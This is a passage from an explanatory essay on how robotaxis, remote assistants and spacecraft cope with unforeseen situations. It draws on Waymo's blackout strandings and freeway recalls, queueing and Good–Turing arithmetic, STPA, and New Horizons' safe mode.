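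Zoox's robotaxis had a similar blind spot. In May 2025 a person on an electric scooter ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the person. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which covered 270 vehicles, Zoox explained that a car that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could lose track of someone lying next to it. Zoox considered the risk lower when the car itself had caused the fall, because a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff to investigate.

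## San Francisco, 2025: a blackout in which many robotaxis asked for help at once

After the Cruise accident, Koopman suggested that a car should wait for a remote assistant before it moves again. That works only if an assistant answers quickly. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Hundreds of driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove through the affected area that day. In the early evening, so many of them sent requests for help that the assistants fell behind, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

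Waymo's software already had a concept for a dark traffic light. It treated the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, and sometimes also asked an assistant to confirm that the car could go. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from three days after the blackout, explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they had little information about the outage as a whole, so each car handled each dark signal more or less as an isolated fault.

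### From noon to eight o'clock

The times below come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) submitted one. The other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also covers the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark. Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble, by its own account |
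| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out. A stationary Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
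| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports than at any other time that day |

The outage was hardly an unknown unknown. Waymo called it a "novel challenge", but SFMTA replied that everyone knows power cuts and earthquakes will happen.

According to Waymo, 829 of its cars were in the outage area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a stop the car could not end without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Some stops had causes other than the outage, such as ordinary congestion. Many cars must have stopped more than once. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, gave the number of stops as the number of cars when it wrote of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled.

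The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but its staff were too busy to record every incident. Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a later hearing that Waymo let passengers finish their trips. A car returning to its depot could also still have to cross intersections where the traffic signals were out.

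### How remote assistance works

When Waymo's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a free assistant with the right training. Assistants do not watch the cars continuously. The assistant reviews the scene, replies with information or a suggested path, and returns to a shared pool. The software can use the advice or reject it. Waymo wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that replies take seconds on average.

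Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. This can be enough because cars need help only occasionally and, on most days, at different times. According to the letter, the software also resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies. At a dark signal, however, a car that had asked for confirmation waited for the reply. The blackout therefore multiplied a kind of question that the software was less likely to resolve before a person replied.

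Waymo plans its staffing from records of past requests by city and time of day, and from projected trips and mileage, none of which accounts for a substation fire.

### Why the assistants fell behind

Suppose 40 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 80 a minute. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) On an ordinary day the cars send an average of 60 questions a minute. If the questions are independent, the number in any given minute typically varies by about the square root of the average, √60 ≈ 8. More than 80 will arrive in fewer than 1% of minutes, and the assistants soon catch up. A bigger fleet needs proportionally less spare capacity, because doubling the number of cars doubles the average but increases the variation by only about 40%.

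Now a blackout raises the rate to 120 a minute and keeps it there. Each minute, 40 more questions arrive than the assistants can clear. After half an hour the queue is

40 × 30 = 1,200 questions,

and a new one has to wait 1,200 / 80 = 15 minutes. The spare capacity that absorbed random variation makes little difference, because the cars are no longer independent. One event has made them all uncertain together, and doubling the fleet would now double the surge.

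In practice the queue stops growing at some point, because waiting cars do not send new questions. The figure of 1,200 applies only to a fleet so large that 1,200 stopped cars hardly reduce the flow. A fleet of 600 cars, each driving for five minutes between questions, at first sends 120 questions a minute. The rate falls as cars stop, and the queue levels off when 400 cars are still moving and sending 80 questions a minute. The other 200, a third of the fleet, are stopped in the road for about 200 / 80 = 2.5 minutes at a time, even though every assistant is working at full speed.

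### Cars that block one another

The queue example treats the cars as separate customers, but on the street they can block one another, as in the pictures that struck Smith in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. If five robotaxis stand in a line, the third cannot act on an answer until the cars ahead have moved. By then the scene may have changed, and the car may have to request help again. Clearing the jam could require releasing the cars in a particular order, which Smith thinks may be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system. He also speculates that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow beyond what a shortage of assistants would cause.

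Similarly, the president of the San Francisco firefighters' union said in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) that when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that it had created a triage system for operational problems. It is not publicly known whether this system takes account of which car is blocking which.

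Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That is fair in that each car did what Waymo designed it to do. But the design let a car wait for an answer in a live traffic lane, which Smith also objects to. If a car pauses in traffic where a human driver would not, he would arguably no longer class it as level 4, SAE's term for a system that can manage its own fallback.

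The surge also slowed the hotline that Waymo provides for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline is for cars stuck in the wrong place, so it and the assistants are busiest at the same time. It had failed before, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without effect and Waymo acted only after a text message from the mayor.

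### Telling the cars about the outage

Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". Staff can now mark an area as blacked out, so one person in effect makes a decision for the whole district that dozens would otherwise make junction by junction. A Waymo director told the hearing that cars in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

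Robotaxis have a good statistical reason to ask less during a blackout, because a signal that looks dark is more likely to be dark. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that on an ordinary day one signal in 10,000 is out, and that the software mistakes one working signal in 10,000 for a dark one. Half of its "dark" readings are then wrong, so it makes sense to check with a person. If 90% of the signals are out and the software is no less accurate, only about one "dark" reading in 90,000 is wrong, and asking a person to confirm it is almost pointless.

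However, the assistants were also confirming that it was safe to go, and a map of the outage does not show who is in the junction. Police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) quotes a passenger whose car kept moving through quieter streets but stopped at a busy junction where many people were crossing. A second opinion is most valuable at a junction like that. The new arrangement leaves the decision to the car's own perception. That may well be good enough, but outsiders cannot tell how much protection the checks provided, because they do not know how often an assistant told a car at a dark signal to wait.

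Remote assistants make mistakes too. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked whether the bus's signals were active. The NTSB found that an assistant in Michigan answered "No" and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The car had noticed the problem and asked the right question, but the software did not reject the wrong answer.

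A mark on a map can also be wrong, and the error then affects every car in the district. If staff forget to remove the mark after the power returns, the harm is probably small as long as the cars still obey any working light they see.

The outage information adds a concept for one kind of event. Waymo's other change, an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, is nearly as specific. An alert based on how long cars have been waiting would work whatever the cause. Zoox told Markey's office that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. Zoox can do this without knowing why the assistants are busy, but keeping more cars off the road does not free one that is already stuck.

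### The Fourth of July, 2026

The next mass stranding in San Francisco followed the fireworks on 4 July 2026, when Waymo cars got stuck among crowds and heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Dark signals were not a cause. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported dozens of stranded cars, and KQED reported more than 30 in a single parking area, but *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) put the total at about a dozen. A car can wait safely for help only while it has power, and tow trucks had to remove some that ran out of battery.

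Waymo blamed extreme congestion and told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed. Human drivers were also stuck, some for hours, so the robotaxis were not the only cause of the jam. Many people in the area also lost phone service. Koopman pointed out to ABC7 that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at once even if the connection holds. It is unclear how many cars lost contact. Waymo had told Markey's office that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, but in gridlock it may not be able to reach one.

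When remote help fails, Waymo can release a car to police or firefighters, who drive it out of the way. This also seems to have gone wrong on 4 July. In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, Mayor Daniel Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after a storm, this time because several cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

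### Planning for the whole fleet

San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis itself, so it has asked the state to require emergency plans. SFMTA wants each company to write a plan suited to the size of its fleet, test it in exercises with the city and update it as the fleet grows. In *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, Barmann (2026) quotes Lurie's version of this demand, "prove it before you deploy it". Such plans would address the weakness that the blackout exposed, a shortage of assistants, which a test of one car at one dark junction cannot reveal.

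To judge such a plan, the city would need to know where cars stopped and for how long. Waymo at first refused to give even the number of stops, calling it a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo released the total but not the locations or durations. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey had asked seven companies how often their cars need it, and all seven refused to say. In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin announced a bill on emergency hotlines and training for first responders, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*. A better hotline would get a blocked ambulance through sooner, but Waymo would still need enough people to answer its cars' requests for help.

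## California freeways, 2026: reporting to engineers, repair and recurrence

A remote assistant can get one stranded car moving, but the fleet will have the same trouble in similar scenes until engineers change the software. Waymo went through a cycle of report and repair in 2026, much of it on the public record. Its cars drove into closed freeway work zones in April and May, the company recalled them in June, and in October cars were entering closed lanes again.

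When a company recalls its robotaxis, it files a description of the defect and the remedy with NHTSA. The remedy is usually new software or a restriction on where the cars drive, so they rarely need to go to a workshop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the spring events. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) give details from a later filing about the autumn events.

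| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix, six times in all |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee starts to review these cases and later restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo pauses freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
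| 16 to 29 June | The vehicles receive new software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 10 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
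| 17 November | Waymo pauses freeway driving nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles |

Sources disagree about two of the November dates. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, says the three cars entered the closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November and the traffic break happened a day later. Waymo changed its software on 6 November, so on Potter's dates the cars were still running the old version. Both events probably happened later. The recall filing dates the three entries to 9 November, after the change, and Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reported on Wednesday 11 November that the traffic break had happened on Tuesday.

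### What each repair covered

According to Waymo's filing, the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs marking the ramps as closed. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' "awareness and response to freeway closures". The Bay Area cars failed differently a month later. They were already on the freeway and drove between the cones that separated their lane from the closed one.

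Waymo attributed this to the software failing to recognise the work zone, giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the first case, the software has no usable concept of the zone. In the second, it may have labelled every cone correctly and still driven between them to avoid another hazard, so more training images of cones would not help.

A passenger's account fits either cause. Elliot Slade was riding on Highway 101 in May when his car reached a work zone. "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away", he said in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). If the software has missed the closure, an empty closed lane looks much like a clear road.

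The June software addressed both causes. It improved recognition of work zones, ranked them higher relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. The last change is the most useful for unforeseen layouts, because the car can slow down before it has identified what is there. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one.

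Waymo submitted the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on 17 June, promising an update once it had deployed a remedy. Its cars began returning to freeways eight days later, after a 37-day pause.

The autumn events show that the repair was incomplete, though it may still have helped. The fleet had grown, and Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly. It is also unclear whether the summer was free of such events or the company's review only started at 1 October. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributed the new entries to "unusual circumstances". One reading is that closed lanes vary widely in appearance, and each repair covered the versions engineers had already seen.

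A California DMV spokesperson told KQED that the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, and that the cars posed "an imminent hazard" where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows that its repairs work. The order applied only to California, but Waymo also stopped freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 30 November, Rivers wrote that the company still had no final remedy.

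Another of Waymo's repairs may have failed. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on while the buses' lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA is now investigating whether the update worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo had deployed the update.

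### Floods: keeping the cars away

On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. The software had a concept for the hazard and applied it correctly, but its response was too weak on faster roads. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy that used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding, but did not change how the cars respond to water.

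Waymo shrank its operational design domain on the day of the event, whereas the work-zone software took weeks. Shrinking the domain is the quickest repair because nobody has to understand the failure in detail first, but it works only when people can predict where the hazard will be. Forecasters can give some warning of a flood, and road agencies can list planned closures. A crew that closes a lane to remove a fallen ladder gives no notice, so the dependable way to avoid closed freeway lanes is to stay off freeways altogether.

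### A police car that means "stay behind"

In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars clear a stretch of freeway without barriers by switching on their lights and weaving slowly across the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap ahead of them where a crew can remove debris or reach a crash. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind because an officer swerving with lights on probably did not want to be passed.

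Officers of the California Highway Patrol were holding traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while others cleared debris. In a video that Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a Waymo car approached the waiting traffic, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car returned to its lane. Rivers adds that it had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

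This is a semantic anomaly. Police cars, flashing lights, lanes and slow traffic are all familiar to driving software, and each has a usual meaning. Drivers may overtake a slow vehicle when there is room. California law requires drivers approaching a parked patrol car with its lights on to move over a lane, if they safely can, before passing it. In a traffic break, the same car and lights mean that nobody may pass. The differences are that the patrol car is weaving and everyone else is staying back.

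The video and the patrol's account show what the car did, but nobody outside Waymo has seen how the software represented the situation. At least three explanations are consistent with the car's behavior.

| Possible explanation | What was wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The software saw slow vehicles with a gap beside them | It had no concept of a traffic break | Teach it the concept |
| It took the patrol cars for emergency vehicles that drivers may pass with care | It had the wrong meaning for familiar lights | Train it on pairs of scenes that differ in how the police car moves |
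| It recognised that it should stay back, but another goal outweighed this | Its priorities | Change the priorities |

Hogan favours something like the first explanation when he writes that such software does not always know how to interpret novel situations, but he is inferring this from the outside. The third explanation is at least as plausible, since Waymo had given misplaced priorities as a possible cause of the May entries. The car's hesitation does not show which explanation is right either, because a car would also hesitate at a gap that was merely too narrow. Waymo's engineers could investigate by replaying the recording in simulation without the patrol cars' lights. If the car behaved the same way, the lights had not affected its behaviour.

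The traffic break was not an unknown unknown. California's Driver Handbook describes traffic breaks and includes an instruction not to try to pass the patrol car, although Hogan suggests that no direct rule covers such an improvised situation. Anyone who had gone through the handbook page by page to list test scenarios would have found it.

### From a report to a new concept

Engineers first need a record of the event. A car's sensors produce far more data than a company can review, so the software flags moments such as hard braking or a request for help. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may not brake hard or request help. The first report may then come from a passenger, a road crew or the police, and the engineers have to find the matching data.

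Staff then have to decide which reports matter and which belong together. In its filing, Waymo mentions no review of the single entry on 11 April until 20 April, the day after five more entries. How staff group the cases also affects the repair. They will improve the reading of ramp signs if they file the Phoenix cases under "missed ramp signs", but filing them under "drove where people were working" gives them reason to check cones, barriers and flagging crews too, though this makes the project bigger and slower.

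The engineers then reconstruct the scene in simulation and vary it, for example with wider gaps between the cones or a lorry hiding the first few. If the new software brakes earlier than the real car did, the recording no longer shows how the traffic behind would have reacted, so the simulated reaction is only an estimate.

Engineers then label the new scenes, add them to the training data and retrain the software, which can introduce new faults. For example, the retrained software may detect closures too readily and brake at 65 mph for a stack of cones on the shoulder. So engineers also test the new version on old scenarios, and a careful company releases it to part of the fleet first.

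After the release, it takes time to learn whether the repair has worked. Waymo had eight closed-lane incidents in the 37 days up to 6 November, or about one every 4.6 days. If such events occur at random with a constant average rate, the probability of seeing none in t days is

e^(−t / 4.6).

Even if the change of 6 November had been useless, Waymo would have had about a 52% chance of seeing no entries in the first three days. That probability falls to 5% only after about 14 days. The true wait is longer because entries at the same closure are not independent. In spring, thirteen entries occurred on three dates.

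That clustering is a general weakness of fleets, because cars with identical software tend to repeat one another's mistakes. A human driver who misreads a row of cones doesn't make the next driver misread it. Seven cars made the same mistake in one day, far too quickly for retraining to help. Once one car is found in a closed lane, though, the company could keep the rest of the fleet off that stretch within minutes, much as staff can now mark a blackout on the cars' map. This could work even if the software didn't understand the closure, as long as somebody noticed the first car.

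### The long tail

Koopman doubts that this cycle can ever be enough on its own. In a 2018 paper, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*, he considers a developer who drives until something goes wrong, fixes it and drives on. Whether this makes the car safe depends on how the surprises are distributed.

In each of two imaginary cities, a car meets one dangerous surprise per 100,000 miles. The first city has 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per million miles, and the second has 10,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. If engineers permanently fix each kind as soon as they have seen it once, the cars in the first city are practically free of surprises after 10 million miles. Each kind has had ten expected occurrences by then, so the chance that a given one is still unseen is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. In the second city, the same mileage reveals only about 1% of the kinds.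 The engineers there have made about 100 repairs, ten times as many as in the first city, but the cars still meet surprises at about 99% of the original rate.

The second distribution has a heavy tail. Koopman concludes that a car facing it must cope with novelty itself, by noticing that a situation is unfamiliar and reaching a safe state.

The argument's weak point is its assumption about what counts as a kind. If each repair covered only one exact scene, every road would look like the second city. But a car that has learned to stay out of any place where people on foot are working has covered thousands of layouts, including some that no engineer has seen. Koopman accepts that generalising from observed cases will help. Waymo's experience that year modestly supports his pessimism, because closed lanes are a broad and well-known category, and two rounds of repair had still not covered it.

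### Estimating how much is still missing

A company can estimate from its own reports which of the two cities it is in. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who worked together as wartime codebreakers, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose that a company has sorted 1,000 reports by kind, and that 50 of them are the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be of a new kind is

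50 / 1,000 = 5%.

This is because 50 of the 1,000 reports are of a kind that does not appear among the other 999. So a report drawn from this source has about a 5% chance of being new relative to 999 others, and the next report should have nearly the same chance relative to 1,000. If pᵢ is the probability that a report is of kind i, the expected number of one-off kinds among n reports is the sum of n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is exactly the probability that a report is of a kind that did not appear in the n − 1 before it. With these numbers, chance alone leaves an error of about one percentage point either way.

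The estimate never uses the number of kinds that exist, which nobody knows. It does rest on other assumptions.

One assumption is that the reports are independent. Waymo's thirteen spring entries show how much this matters. Counting by car gives six entries past ramp signs and seven between cones, so no kind occurred only once and the estimate is 0%. If entries on the same date count as one, ramp signs came up twice and cones once, and the estimate is 1 in 3. Thirteen events are too few for a serious estimate either way, but a company with thousands of reports also has to choose whether to count by car or by date.

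The estimate also depends on how finely staff sort cases. If they file "cones at night" and "cones in rain" separately, more kinds appear only once and the estimate rises.

The method also assumes that future reports come from the same source as past ones. Opening in a new city, starting freeway service or making a repair breaks this assumption. Suppose engineers eliminate the kinds behind 800 of every 1,000 reports. The 50 reports of new kinds then make up 25% of the remaining 200, up from 5% of the original 1,000, although the cars meet new kinds no more often than before. It is therefore better to track new kinds per mile. If the 1,000 reports came from 50 million miles, the cars would initially meet one new kind per million miles. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would meet one every two and a half days.

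The most serious limitation is that the estimate covers only reported events. If a car drives through a closure at night, the software doesn't flag it and nobody reports it, the event isn't counted. A figure of 5% also doesn't indicate how dangerous the new kinds of event will be.

### Safety as continuing control

Engineers can also look for surprises without waiting for a report. They can build rare scenes on a closed track, search old recordings for moments when the software's predictions failed, or ask road crews and highway patrols what they do that might confuse a machine. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a more systematic method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). The analyst lists every action a controller can take, then asks when each would be dangerous if taken, omitted, taken at the wrong time, stopped too soon, or continued too long.

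For "overtake a slow vehicle", the first question is when overtaking would be dangerous even though the next lane is clear. One answer is when the slow vehicle is holding traffic back on purpose, as in a traffic break. For "wait for an officer's signal", the last question leads to the other recall that Waymo filed on 19 November. According to Claims Journal, a car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer, and a collision followed. The software probably dropped the instruction when it could no longer detect the officer, but the published description doesn't confirm this. STPA still relies on the analyst's imagination, and somebody has to know about traffic breaks to answer the first question.

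The method follows from Leveson's wider view of safety, which she set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The software controls the car, Waymo's committees control the software and the conditions in which it runs, and NHTSA and the California DMV control Waymo. At each level the controller acts on a model of what it controls and needs continual feedback to keep that model accurate as conditions change.

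On this view, Waymo's June repair depended on the assumption that cars with the new software would stay out of closures, and somebody had to keep checking that assumption. The company could have decided in advance what evidence would refute it. If Waymo had chosen to pause freeway driving after the first new entry into a closure, the pause could have started in October instead of mid-November. But such a strict rule would move trips onto city streets, where cars meet many more pedestrians and crossings, and one odd event could shut a service that is safer than the alternative. A threshold of two or three separate occasions might be more sensible. Without any threshold, the people who want to keep the service running decide case by case whether the latest event is serious.

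California's restriction was a control action from a higher level, and it worked without a diagnosis. Deciding when to lift it is harder. The DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter, but the cars can't gather driverless freeway experience while the restriction lasts. Waymo says it still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) describes the order as covering tests too, so Waymo's tests may be in other states.

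### What the crash comparison measures

Waymo responds to criticism by citing its crash record. According to its latest figures, its driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes per mile than the estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes that cause any injury. Waymo produces the comparison itself, and the result depends on how well the human estimate matches the roads and the reporting of minor crashes. But these details can't easily explain such a large gap, so the figures are good evidence that the cars have, on average, hurt fewer people per mile than human drivers would have.

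An average over all miles contains little information about rare situations. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars had 5. If work zones then caused one more Waymo crash, the reduction would still be 94%. The same arithmetic can support Waymo, because the cars would remain much safer overall if serious harm from closed lanes were rare enough. But it doesn't establish that the harm is that rare on freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, according to Parks in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and has paused them twice since, so most of the miles probably come from city streets.

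The comparison also omits dangerous events that happen to end without a crash. Waymo reported no collisions in the eleven closed-lane incidents of October and November, so they add nothing to its crash rate. Yet even if nearly one in four such incidents led to a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in eleven. Road crews are most at risk, since they rely on every driver to stay on the other side of the cones.

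## Spacecraft and aircraft: falling back without knowing what is wrong

When Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes, the company could take them off the freeways while engineers looked for the cause. A spacecraft in deep space has to pause its work by itself. In July 2015, when NASA's New Horizons probe was approaching Pluto, its radio signals took about four and a half hours to reach Earth, so a reply to any message would have taken about nine hours to arrive. Designers therefore give spacecraft a fallback called safe mode, which works even if nobody yet knows what has gone wrong.

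### What a spacecraft does in safe mode

The flight software continually checks data from the spacecraft's equipment against stored rules. Rogers and Flanigan write in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution* that a serious anomaly during normal cruise makes the New Horizons software suspend the command sequence it is running. Those commands were written for a healthy spacecraft, and one of them may have caused the anomaly.

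The software then secures power and temperature. It turns off instruments and other equipment that the spacecraft can do without, and a spacecraft with solar panels turns them towards the Sun. Suppose the equipment uses 200 watts, the panels supply 150 and the battery holds 1,000 watt-hours. The battery will be empty in

1,000 / (200 − 150) = 20 hours.

Turning off 80 watts of instruments reduces consumption to 120 watts, and the battery starts to charge. NASA requires a safe state to be "power-positive" in this sense. The spacecraft must also keep a stable temperature and orientation, transmit a signal, and be able to receive commands without needing any immediately.

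A spacecraft needs some control of its orientation to point its antenna at Earth, but the equipment that normally provides this control may be what has failed. Air Force Safety Center's *Self aid in space* describes a satellite that switches to a control mode that is less precise but uses less hardware or simpler rules. New Horizons spins about the axis of its main antenna, which keeps the dish steady. If its stored trajectories are no longer valid, it cannot work out where Earth is, so it finds the Sun with a sensor and points a smaller antenna there. Pluto was then about 33 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. At that distance, Earth always appears within about 1/33 of a radian, or 1.7 degrees, of the Sun, so an antenna with a fairly wide beam covers both.

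After that the spacecraft waits for engineers. A stuck thruster, a memory error caused by radiation and a mistyped command can all turn a spacecraft away from the Sun, and the same response works for all three. It secures energy, a tolerable temperature and contact with Earth, which the spacecraft needs whatever the fault. By contrast, Cruise's software in San Francisco had to determine what its car had hit and where before it could choose a fallback.

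Safe mode depends on people having chosen the right measurements and limits, since a fault that doesn't affect those measurements won't trigger it. It also depends on the spacecraft being somewhere it can safely stop work. Between planets, it doesn't obstruct anyone and is unlikely to hit anything.

### New Horizons, July 2015

On 3 July 2015, eleven days before New Horizons was due to pass Pluto, engineers loaded the flyby commands onto its backup computer. The next day, they were writing the same commands to the main computer's permanent memory while that computer was compressing earlier observations, and the two tasks together overloaded the processor. The spacecraft switched to the backup computer, entered safe mode and radioed Earth, according to notes from NASA's briefing in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015). Engineers lost the main computer's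 signal, looked for the backup's and found it within 90 minutes.

NASA concluded that the spacecraft had no hardware or software fault. The cause was a hard-to-detect timing flaw in the commands. The computer could compress data or write to memory but could not do both at once, so the incident resembles a semantic anomaly. The spacecraft needed no rule about that combination because its software responded to the overload itself.

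The mission lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close flyby because of the interruption. The Daily Herald's *Pluto mission almost failed at crucial point* explains that a spinning spacecraft cannot photograph Pluto. Alan Stern, the mission's lead scientist, also chose to give up observations so that the team could concentrate on preparing for the flyby. The spacecraft was still 8 or 9 million miles from Pluto, and the pictures from close range would be far more valuable.

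The same response ten days later could have ruined the mission, because New Horizons could not stop at Pluto or come back for a second pass, and recovering from the July anomaly had taken three days. For the nine days around closest approach, engineers therefore put the spacecraft into a separate "Encounter State", in which the software would not suspend the commands and would try to save as many observations as possible.

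If a computer reset during this period, it would restart and rejoin the timetable after about seven minutes. The engineers had scheduled each essential type of observation more than once, far enough apart that one reset would not spoil them all. They had also stored the commands on both computers and rehearsed parts of the sequence on the spacecraft itself in 2012 and 2013.

Encounter State needed no more diagnosis than safe mode did, but someone had to know in advance when waiting would become the greater danger. Rogers and Flanigan explain that the engineers started Encounter State early enough that, if the spacecraft entered safe mode just beforehand, the team would have time to find and correct the fault and restart the sequence before the essential observations. On 4 July the sequence was still three days from its planned start, and it started on time.

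### Deep Space 1: a diagnosis limited to hardware

Safe mode avoids the need for a diagnosis by giving up the planned work. NASA's Remote Agent software was meant to diagnose faults on board so that the spacecraft could keep working. In May 1999 it took control of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft built to test new technology. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the software's three parts. A planner turned goals into a timetable, an executive sent commands to carry it out, and a diagnostic program called Livingstone worked out the condition of the hardware.

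Livingstone's model of each component listed the modes the component could be in, such as on, off, stuck on or stuck off for a switch. After each command, Livingstone compared the sensor readings with its models' predictions. If they differed, it looked for the most likely combination of modes that would explain every reading.

Suppose the executive turns off a switch but a sensor still reports a current. With invented numbers, say that a switch sticks once in 1,000 times and any sensor gives a false reading once in 10,000. A stuck switch is then ten times as likely as a false reading, so it makes sense to send the command again. Now add a second sensor, which reports that the switch is in the "off" position. For the switch to be stuck, this second sensor must be wrong, and the chance of both faults is

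1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million.

A single false reading from the current sensor, at 1 in 10,000, is now the better explanation by a factor of 1,000.

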